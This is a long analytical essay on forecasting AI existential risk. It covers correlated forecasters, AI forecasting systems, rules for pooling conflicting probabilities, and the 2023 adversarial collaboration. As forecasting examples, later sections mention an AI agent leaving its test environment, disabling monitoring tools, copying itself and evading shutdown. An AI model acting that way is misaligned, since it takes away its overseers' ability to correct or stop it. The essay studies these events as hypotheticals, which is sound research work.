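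If the correlation ρ were 0.3, the tournament's 80 superforecasters would be equivalent to 3.2 independent forecasters and its 30 or so AI experts to 3.1. Even an unlimited number of forecasters with that correlation would be equivalent to no more than 1/ρ, or 3.3. Nobody can measure the true correlation for a question that hasn't resolved, but the example shows why group size is a poor basis for choosing between the two groups.

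### How well AI systems forecast

AI systems have recently become serious forecasters alongside the human groups. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

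In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournament results to exhibition matches, but he now thinks the systems are close to skilled humans. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although they normally do better in teams. The institute acknowledged that the comparison was ageing and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

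Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems rely on the market prices in their instructions, since one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested how much forecasters add to those prices. On an index where perfect forecasts score 100 and answering 50% every time scores 50, repeating the price would score 70.9. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system (76.6) and the median superforecaster (75.6) came closest, and the superforecasters had also seen the prices.

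The institute's own basic models scored 68.1 with the prices and 51.5 without them. More elaborate systems presumably depend less on the price. But forecasts of AI catastrophe have no comparable price to start from, because a bet on extinction could never pay out. A system that is good at improving on a market's estimate may be much worse at forecasting without one.

AI systems also share human forecasters' poor record on AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium problems, famous questions in mathematics, that year. In a test about a year earlier, AI systems were also significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how likely an economic slump is if a given party wins an election. Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on such conditions. When researchers tell a model to assume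 that AI will advance quickly, it tends to raise all its AI-related forecasts without working out what would follow.

Tetlock and others are now using AI systems to forecast AI risk in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook project. Harford reports that the systems' estimates of the chance of AI killing about a tenth of humanity were under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, and that their estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 was 8.5%. The systems also forecast much smaller AI disasters, down to a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses, and people can check those forecasts within a few years.

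This seems a better test than benchmark scores because it concerns harm. But it may not help us tell who is right about the largest disasters, because superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts for smaller ones in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey.

### Why 241 language models are not 241 opinions

In November 2026, the psychologist Julian Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. He reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that their median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The models' 10% doesn't conflict with the Automatic AI Risks Outlook's lower figures, because the AI Impacts question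 has no deadline and includes disempowerment without deaths.

The models' agreement near 10% is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had studied AI separately, because the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing. Those collections probably include this question and earlier answers to it. The models' 10% falls between the researchers' median of 5% and mean of 16.2%, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Developers also train models to answer in particular ways, and if they use similar methods, that would make the answers more alike too.

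The formula for correlated errors gives an idea of how little the number of models matters:

| Correlation between errors | Independent forecasters that 241 models are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 241 |
| 0.1 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

Some of Kauk's findings could reflect more than repetition. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. If models have begun to understand their own abilities, the more capable ones might identify dangers that the others miss. Or they might just reproduce the literature on AI risk more fully. Longer reasoning hardly changed the models' best estimates, though it raised the upper end of their plausible ranges. Newer models' estimates were closer together, which could reflect better judgement or more shared training data.

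Kauk suggests distinguishing between these explanations by withholding published estimates of AI risk from a model's training data and seeing whether its answer stays the same. Until someone does that, a forecaster who has already accounted for the surveys of AI researchers should treat the models' 10% as mostly a repeat of that evidence.

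## Combining conflicting forecasts into one probability

After allowing for shared sources and comparing track records, someone may still have two forecasts she can't dismiss, such as the 20% and 0.12% from the 2023 study. To get one number, she has to pool them, which means combining them by a stated rule. The choice of rule can change the result a lot. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the mean was nearly twice the median.

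By the 1980s, statisticians had proposed many rules for combining probabilities, which *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys and classifies. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) concludes that the right rule depends on what the forecasters know and how the group intends to use the combined probability.

### One pair of forecasts, several answers

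The arithmetic mean adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of forecasters. The median is the middle forecast, or the mean of the middle two if the number of forecasters is even. The geometric mean of odds multiplies everyone's odds together and takes the nth root, where n is the number of forecasters. Extremizing moves a pooled forecast further from 50% by raising its odds to a power above 1. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities and o₁ to oₙ are the matching odds, then

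arithmetic mean = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n

geometric mean of odds = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

extremized odds = (pooled odds)^a, with a above 1

A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012. The product of these odds is 0.0003, and its square root is 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%. Raising 0.0173 to the power 1.5 gives 0.0023.

| Rule | Result for 20% and 0.12% |
|---|---|
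| Arithmetic mean | 10.1% |
| Median | 10.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with a power of 1.5 | 0.23% |

The highest answer is 44 times the lowest. With a power of 2.5, the last row would be 0.004%, about a thirtieth of the sceptics' own estimate.

With only two forecasts, the median is the same as the arithmetic mean. In a larger group, outliers have little effect on the median, which is often useful, but it can jump when opinion splits into camps. If 11 people say 0.12% and 10 say 20%, the median is 0.12%. If one of the 11 switches to 20%, the median becomes 20%. The same change moves the arithmetic mean only from 9.6% to 10.5%, and the geometric mean of odds from 1.5% to 1.9%.

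Each rule also has a weighted form for people who trust some forecasters more than others, with weights that add up to 1. The weighted arithmetic mean is the sum of each probability times its weight. The weighted geometric mean is the product of each forecaster's odds raised to the power of their weight. To find the weighted median, the forecasts are sorted from lowest to highest and their weights are added in that order until the total reaches one half.

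| Weight on the worried group | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.45% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 15.0% | 6.2% |

Tripling the worried group's weight from 25% to 75% roughly triples the arithmetic mean, but it raises the geometric mean nearly fourteenfold.

### Averaging probabilities

Suppose two engineers inspect a bridge. One gives it a 50% chance of collapsing under the next lorry, and the other says one in a billion. One of them has badly misread the structure, and the lorry driver can't tell which. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance of a collapse is the average of their estimates, or about 25%. Taking the geometric mean of their odds instead gives about 0.003%, which is low enough that the driver might decide to cross.

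The arithmetic mean is the right rule when the forecasts come from rival models, exactly one of which is correct. Each forecast's weight is then the probability that its model is correct. Someone who thinks the worried group and the sceptics are equally likely to have the right account of AI should say 10%.

The arithmetic mean hardly responds to differences between very small probabilities. If the sceptics lowered their forecast from 0.12% to one in a million, the mean would fall only from 10.06% to 10.00%. Such a small change is reasonable if their extra confidence is no sign that they are right, but a mistake if it comes from strong new evidence.

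Dietrich and List think arithmetic pooling can be a fair way to represent a group's opinions, but not a good way to combine its knowledge. They cite a theorem showing that, with more than two possible outcomes, only a weighted arithmetic mean meets two conditions. The combined probability of an event must depend only on the probabilities people gave that event, and if everyone gives the same probabilities, the group must adopt them.

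The drawback of this fairness is that a person's weight has to be the same for every event, even though someone might want to trust biologists more about engineered viruses and economists more about growth. For example, one forecaster might give extinction 20%, a lesser disaster 30% and a good outcome 50%, while another gives them 10%, 10% and 80%. If we take the first person's figure for extinction, the second person's for the lesser disaster and the average for the good outcome, the probabilities add up to only 95%.

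Averaging can also go wrong when a forecast has several steps, as Carlsmith's does. Suppose one person gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving this century and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, for a total of 45%. Another person says 10% for each step, for a total of 1%. The average of the two totals is 23%. But if we average each step first, we get 50% and 30%, which multiply to 15%. If one of the two people is right and we don't know which, 23% is correct. This is because if AGI arrives, the first person is probably the one who is right, so the estimate for the second step should lean towards her 50%. It's therefore safer to combine whole forecasts than to combine their steps.

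### Averaging odds

The geometric mean of odds has a different justification. Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling for people who have the same information but interpret it differently. They argue that such a group should get the same result whether it pools its forecasts before or after everyone learns something new, a condition they call external Bayesianity.

If both groups in the 2023 study learned of a finding with a likelihood ratio of 5, the worried group's probability would rise from 20% to 56% and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 0.6%.

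| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 36% | 28% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8.0% | 8.0% |

Suppose a finding multiplies every expert's odds by 5. The geometric mean of their odds is also multiplied by 5, so the group's answer is the same whether the finding is revealed before or after pooling. With the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, someone could change the group's answer by choosing when to reveal the finding. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* describes geometric pooling, also called logarithmic pooling, as averaging the experts' evidence.

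However, the arithmetic mean gives different answers here only because we kept the weights equal after the finding. Suppose the finding had a 50% chance of turning up if a catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. The worried group would then have given it an 18% chance overall, and the sceptics 10%. Since the worried group predicted it better, Bayes' rule raises the probability that their account is right from 50% to 64%. With these new weights, the average of 56% and 0.6% is 36%, the same as when we pooled first. Geometric pooling with fixed weights also gives the same answer in either order, but it never gives more weight to the forecaster who predicted the evidence better, which is a serious loss if the forecasters have rival models.

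A single forecast near zero can also sharply lower the geometric mean of odds. If nine people say 20% and one says one in a billion, the geometric mean of odds gives 3.5%, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 18%. If the tenth person says zero, the geometric mean gives zero whatever the others say. This sensitivity helps if the tenth person has decisive evidence, but it badly distorts the pooled forecast if she typed a number carelessly.

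The geometric result also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. With only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the two forecasts pool to 1.7%. Suppose the worried group splits its remaining 80% into 60% for safe AGI and 20% for no AGI, while the sceptics split theirs into about 20% and 80%. Taking the geometric mean for each of the three outcomes and rescaling them to total 100% raises the pooled probability of catastrophe to 2.0%, even though neither group has changed its forecast of catastrophe.

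One way to choose between the two means is to ask which errors matter. The Brier score, which measures squared error, is almost the same for forecasts of 1% and 0.01%. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes 0.01% much more than 1% if the event occurs. Compared with picking one forecaster at random, the arithmetic mean gives the largest guaranteed improvement in the Brier score, and the geometric mean of odds gives the largest in the logarithmic score. Someone who cares about the difference between 1% and 0.01% therefore has some reason to prefer the geometric mean.

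In principle, a Bayesian could treat each forecast as evidence and update on it instead of choosing between averages. To do so, she would need to know how likely the worried group was to end up at 20% if AI is dangerous, and how likely if it is safe. Dietrich and List doubt that groups could agree on a model of these likelihoods. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, identify conditions under which this method gives the same answer as geometric pooling, but they describe those conditions as restrictive.

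### When to extremize

A simple average can be too cautious when the forecasters know different things. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two people each see it land heads once. Each concludes that the chance it's the two-headed coin is 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1. If they watched the same toss, the combined probability should stay at 2/3. If they watched separate tosses, it should be 4/5, or odds of 4 to 1, which is the square of each person's odds. Nobody can tell from the two forecasts alone which answer is right.

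*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why real forecasts might need the same correction. First, people who know that they lack some of the evidence stay closer to 50%. The group as a whole has more of the evidence than any one member, but averaging their forecasts doesn't remove this caution. Second, errors near either end of the scale pull the arithmetic mean towards 50%, because someone whose best estimate should be 99% can err upwards by at most one percentage point but downwards by far more. The median doesn't have this problem, and arguably neither does the geometric mean of odds, so extremizing 1.7% would have to rely on the first reason.

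The right amount of extremizing falls quickly as forecasters share more of their evidence. In Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar's model, if two people each use a tenth of all the relevant information, the typical correction multiplies their average forecast, on a scale similar to log odds, by 2.1 when their information doesn't overlap, by 1.4 when half of it does, and by 1.06 when nine-tenths does. Baron and colleagues also found cases in which the best power was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already much too extreme. A power of 0.75 would turn 1.7% into 4.6%.

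Extremizing a forecast away from 50% can push it the wrong way. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, although it's closer to 50%, because it's further from the usual rate. Each forecaster has already included that rate, so an average counts it more than once, and the correction should move the answer away from it.

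For AI catastrophe, the direction therefore depends on the probability that both sides would have given before looking at their own evidence. If b is the odds for that starting point and g is the pooled odds, the corrected odds are b × (g / b)^a. With a power of 1.5, the results are:

| Shared starting point | What 1.7% becomes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.23% |
| 5% | 0.98% |
| 1% | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 6.7% |

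The usual formula implicitly assumes the prior in the top row, that AI is as likely as not to cause an existential catastrophe. Few people would start from that prior, so 0.23% is the hardest of the pooled answers to defend.

The two groups had already shared most of their evidence, so there is little reason to extremize. Lichtendahl and colleagues find that when experts share information that the person pooling their forecasts doesn't have, the best combined forecast can be less extreme than the average.

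### How the rules do on resolved questions

Geometric pooling has done well on questions whose answers can be checked. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a formula that averages forecasters' log odds and then extremizes the result, moving it further from 50%. The formula beat several widely used rules on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts.

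The forecasting site Metaculus offers a larger test. The table gives the average logarithmic score for 847 of its resolved yes-or-no questions, where lower is better:

| Rule | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.438 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.409 | 0.370 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with a power of 2.5 | 0.430 | 0.386 |

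The geometric mean scored best in both columns, though the differences were modest. Always giving the right answer 64.5% would score 0.438, and always giving it 66.4% would score 0.409. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved every rule's score by more than switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean did.

Extremizing with a power of 2.5 made the geometric mean worse on this test, while a power of 1.5 did better than no extremizing on a set of recent questions. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* advises caution about extremizing, partly because analysts choose the power and can pick one that happens to fit past results. The best power can also change over time. By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% in the period that followed, so a power that suited the earlier forecasts would have been too strong for the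 later ones.

Defenders of the arithmetic mean argue that forecasters' underconfidence may explain much of the success of the geometric mean of odds. When all the forecasts are below 50%, the geometric mean of odds is lower than the arithmetic mean, so it works partly like mild extremizing. It would lose that advantage with forecasters who were already confident enough.

We can't learn much from this about forecasts of 0.12%. The Metaculus test used probabilities between 1% and 99%, so the sceptics' forecast would have fallen outside that range. Testing the rules on rare events would also take a lot of questions. Suppose the rules gave the same pooled answers as here on a set of independent questions, and none of the events happened. We would need about 50 such questions to favour 1.7% over 10% by 100 to 1, and about 310 to favour 0.23% over 1.7% by the same margin. Nobody has hundreds of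 resolved questions about possible AI catastrophes, and questions about the same few AI systems wouldn't be independent.

### Weighting forecasters by test results

The weights could come from a test instead of from judgement. The best-known way to do this is Roger Cooke's method. The organisers first ask experts calibration questions, usually about quantities in their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the true answer should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below them.

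If the expert judges her own uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers will fall below her low values, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above her high values. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much as she did. To calculate it, analysts take

2n × Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where n is the number of questions, the pᵢ are the four expected shares and the sᵢ are the actual ones. They then compare the result with a standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom).

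Experts also get an information score, which is higher if their ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and analysts usually give no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff. Suppose three experts answer 20 questions, and their misses fall evenly on both sides:

| Expert | True answers outside her range | Calibration | Information | Weight |
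|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 2 of 20 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 51% |
| Petra | 4 of 20 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 48% |
| Olga | 8 of 20 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.6% |

Olga gives the narrowest ranges but gets almost no weight because the truth fell outside them so often. Petra misses slightly more often than she should, but her narrower ranges almost make up for it. The analysts then use these weights to take an arithmetic mean of the experts' answers to the questions the analysts want answered.

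Researchers have used Cooke's method to assess nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions, food poisoning and the melting of ice sheets. In most studies that allow a comparison, its weights did better than equal weights. The advantage shrinks when analysts set the weights with some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest, because high scores are partly luck.

Calibration questions for AI risk should cover the steps the camps disagree about, such as how often safeguards fail and how governments respond, since benchmark scores mostly test views about how fast AI will improve. Organisers could ask how many hours a company will take to notice that an AI agent has left its test environment, or how many of the next 20 major models outside testers will catch disabling a monitoring tool. Worried and sceptical forecasters would need to expect different answers, or the test couldn't distinguish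 between them. The questions should also cover many companies and kinds of incident, so that one surge in AI ability doesn't decide most of them.

Both camps should also agree beforehand that the questions are relevant. Otherwise, a sceptic could say that a safeguard that failed in testing has nothing to do with extinction, and a worried forecaster could say the same about one that worked. Even a good forecasting test would mainly show who understands present AI systems and the institutions around them. Until someone runs such a test, weights close to equal would be a sensible default, because the groups in the 2022 tournament were similarly accurate.

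### Choosing a rule and reporting the result

Before pooling anything, we should work out why the forecasts differ:

| Why they differ | What to do | Result for 20% and 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| The forecasters answered different questions | Don't pool them | None |
| They have rival accounts, one of which is right | Weighted arithmetic mean | 10% with equal weights |
| They interpret the same evidence slightly differently | Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% |
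| They share a prior but have separate evidence | Multiply their odds and divide by the prior odds | 2.9% if the prior is 1% |

The two groups in the 2023 study answered the same question after a long exchange of evidence, so the choice is between the middle two rows. The arithmetic mean seems to fit them better, because they disagreed mainly about how the world works and a 167-fold gap is hard to call a slight difference in interpretation. The geometric mean makes more sense within a camp, for example to combine forecasts of 0.1% and 0.5% from two sceptics. A forecaster can use both rules by taking the geometric mean within each camp and then the arithmetic mean of the results.

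She still has to decide how likely each camp is to be right. Equal weights have no special justification here, because the study's organisers selected both groups. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a similar problem, in which one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and you have no idea which to trust. Equal weights are a natural choice in that case, but anyone who has read the arguments about AI risk probably finds one side more convincing, and their weights should reflect that.

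Whoever combines the forecasts should choose the pooling rule before seeing its result and publish the individual forecasts alongside the pooled one. A pooled forecast of 10% could come from a group in which everyone says 10% or from one in which half say 20% and half say nearly 0%. *Opinion Pooling*, a survey of the field, covers imprecise probabilities, which let a group give a range when a single number would hide too much.

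A useful report of the 2023 study would give the medians of 20% and 0.12%, the number of people behind each, and the pooled figure of 10%, and would state that the pooling weighted the two medians equally. A reader who thinks the sceptics are three times as likely to be right could then reweight the medians and get 5%.

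## How evidence and debate should change the forecasts

A reader who pools the two groups' forecasts and gets 10% should still change that number when she sees new evidence. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the worried group's 20% to about 43% and the sceptics' 0.12% to about 0.36%. Both groups' odds triple, so the worried group's odds are still 208 times the sceptics', but the gap in percentage points more than doubles.

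Evidence that both sides interpret in the same way therefore brings their forecasts together only if it is overwhelming. With a likelihood ratio of 10,000, the worried group would reach 99.96% and the sceptics 92%. Weaker evidence leaves their odds as far apart as before, unless the sceptics assign it a higher likelihood ratio than the worried group does.

### What quiet years show

Even ten quiet years would be only weak evidence for the sceptics. A worried forecaster who spreads her 20% evenly over the years to 2100 gives ten quiet years a 97.3% chance, and a sceptic gives them 99.98%. Ten such years would therefore favour the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.03, and someone who began evenly divided between the two views would move to 50.7% in favour of the sceptic.

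The worried forecaster's estimate would fall from 20% to about 18%, because ten of the risky years would have passed. She would have learned almost nothing about how dangerous the remaining years are.

Years without a catastrophe are stronger evidence against forecasters who expect one soon than against those who expect one later. If someone gives extinction a 70% chance within three years, surviving those years is more than three times as likely on the view of a sceptic who gives it almost no chance. Most worried forecasters don't predict such a high risk so soon, so any evidence that could settle much of the disagreement within a decade has to come from arguments or from events short of catastrophe.

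### Eight weeks of debate

The most thorough attempt to change forecasters' minds through argument is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics from the 2022 tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. For the worried group, they looked for 11 people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Several of the worried participants also had strong public track records on short-run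 forecasts.

The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays and other material on AI risk before the study began. Participants then argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when exchanges became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change a forecaster's probability. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

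| Forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The worried group's median odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. By then, the two groups' ranges nearly met, with the most worried sceptic at 2% and the least worried member of the other group at 2.4%.

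Much of this movement had little to do with the debate. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that politicians and the public had responded to AI risk better than they expected after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one now thought it more likely that a takeover would happen without an existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error in a forecast.

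In a survey at the end, both groups listed the best arguments for each position, and their lists mostly matched, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the worried group's case left out that group's first argument, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own main argument was the reverse, that many things have to go wrong for everyone to die, so they may have missed the part of the worried group's case that most directly opposed theirs.

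Opponents who collaborate often change their beliefs slightly. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such collaborations. About 34% said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated, often because each side had refined its theory without giving it up.

Another reader of the institute's summary thought the failure to persuade was itself strong evidence, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and one that doesn't persuade smart people with good forecasting records probably isn't an exception. The failure does seem to be evidence against the danger, but its strength is doubtful, because the organisers had picked sceptics who already knew the question and had given the danger a low probability. Suppose there was a 30% chance that they would raise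 their forecasts to 1% or more if the case for danger was sound, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. Their failure to do so then has a likelihood ratio of 0.78 (0.7 / 0.9), which would lower a forecast of 20% to 16%. The worried group's refusal to accept the sceptics' arguments is also evidence, in the opposite direction.

### Today's forecast has to allow for tomorrow's

Forecasters can also say in advance how they would respond to events that haven't happened yet. Their answers have to fit together in a particular way. For any piece of evidence E that someone might see,

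credence now = P(E) × credence if E + P(not E) × credence if not E

Someone's credence today must equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she expects to be more worried on average next year, she has a reason to be more worried now.

Carlsmith applied this rule to AI risk. Someone who puts the risk at 5% today but sees a 40% chance that she will later put it at 25% is inconsistent. Her expected future forecast is at least 10% (0.4 × 25%), even if she would put the risk at zero otherwise. She has to raise today's forecast, lower the 40%, or decide that the future evidence shouldn't move her as far as 25%.

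So someone with a credence of p can consistently give at most a p / r chance to ever reaching a higher credence of r. A sceptic at 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance to reaching the worried group's current credence. Carlsmith went from 5% to more than 10% in about a year, which was consistent only if he had given such a rise at most a 50% chance.

The rule allows someone to think she will probably become less worried. A forecaster at 20% might see a 75% chance that her forecast will fall to 5% if safety research succeeds, and a 25% chance that it will rise to 65% if the research fails. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 20%. She would probably look back and think she had been too alarmed, though her forecast was reasonable when she made it.

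It also shows when a forecaster keeps being slightly surprised in the same direction. Someone who raises her forecast a little after nearly every new AI model, and expects to keep doing so, should include those expected rises in her forecast now.

### Scoring a question by what it would teach

Participants and organisers of the 2023 study came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all about events before 2030. The participants spent about ten minutes each on forecasts for the 33 most promising questions and about an hour each on four of them. For every question, they gave the probability that the event would happen and their forecast of existential catastrophe if it did. The organisers then used the averaging rule to work out each participant's forecast of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

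To rank the questions, the study scored each one's value of information, which is how much someone expects the answer to change their forecast. If C is the crux and U is the catastrophe, the score is

P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

where D measures how far a new credence q is from an old credence p:

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Rosenberg and colleagues use logarithms because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. They illustrate the score with Alice, a forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her forecast to 28% if it did. If it doesn't, her forecast should fall to 15.7% under the averaging rule, since 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% is about 20%.

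Using base-10 logarithms, D is 0.0080 for the move to 28% and 0.0027 for the move to 15.7%. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives a value of information of 0.0045. The most informative possible question would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen, and its value to Alice, who starts at 20%, would be 0.217. Her crux provides 2.1% of that maximum, about as much as the worried group's better questions.

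A question about a dramatic event has no value as evidence if neither answer would change the forecast. The data and code in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* include Eve, a sceptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 3%. She gave a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but she would have kept her forecast of catastrophe at 3% whether or not that happened.

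### What would move each side

Some much-discussed questions turned out to be worthless to the median person in both groups. These included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release. Participants gave more useful answers about these events:

| Event by 2030 | Worried group: chance | Worried group: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
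|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers conclude that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their forecasts | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
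| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

(Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The figures are separate medians, so they don't average out exactly.)

Each group's most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. They would probably be responding to evidence rather than following the crowd, because if someone whose reasoning they trust has become much more or less worried by 2030, there is probably new evidence that would convince them too. But if alignment researchers changed their minds, the worried group would cut its forecast to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change their forecast at all.

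The question in the first row is the best candidate for bringing the groups together. It concerns what METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude. The median forecasts imply that a positive finding would have a likelihood ratio of about 9 for the sceptics and 1.1 for the worried group. The worried group's odds would then be 33 times the sceptics', down from more than 200 times. However, the sceptics gave such a finding only a 1% chance, so most of the convergence they could expect would come from the worried group lowering its odds if there was no such finding.

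Rosenberg and colleagues measured this for every pair of opponents with a score they call the value of discrimination. In the median pair for this question, a sceptic they call Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20% and a worried participant they call Yael put it at 22.9%. Blake gave the positive finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. If testers reported it, Blake would rise to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening their disagreement. If testers didn't report it, Blake would stay near 0.20% and Yael would fall to 19.4%.

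To weight the two cases, the researchers pooled Blake's and Yael's probabilities for the finding using the geometric mean of odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap between their forecasts is then about one percentage point smaller than the current gap of 22.7 points. On the study's logarithmic scale, the reduction is about 5%, one of the largest for any question.

Even that small reduction depends on Yael being too confident that the finding will come. If we use her own 31.5% instead of the pooled 22.2%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because anyone who follows the averaging rule expects her forecast to stay the same on average. Two consistent people can expect to converge only if at least one of them seems to be wrong about what evidence will turn up. That is probably why weeks of searching didn't produce a question that would settle the dispute.

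Looking at one question at a time may also have understated how much evidence could change the groups' forecasts. Participants never said how they would respond if several surprising events happened together. Two independent events with a likelihood ratio of 9 each would multiply a sceptic's odds by 81, but such events may not be independent, since an AI system that can evade shutdown is probably also more likely to acquire resources without permission.

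### Evidence with no agreed direction

Some evidence could push people further apart because they disagree about whether it is good news. Participants estimated the probability that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. The median was 43% in the worried group and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every member of the worried group.

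If such growth did happen, 10 of the 22 participants would think existential catastrophe more likely, eight would think it less likely, and four wouldn't change their forecasts. Some reasoned that AI capable of producing such growth would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Others thought that people could get that much useful work from AI only if they had learned to control it. Six of the 11 worried participants took the second view, so the usual description of the two groups leaves out a disagreement among the worried participants.

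People also interpret the same wording differently. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous might read "an AI resists shutdown" as a system fighting off governments, while a sceptic might picture a laboratory program that technically meets the definition. Their stated responses would differ even if they would respond identically to any particular event.

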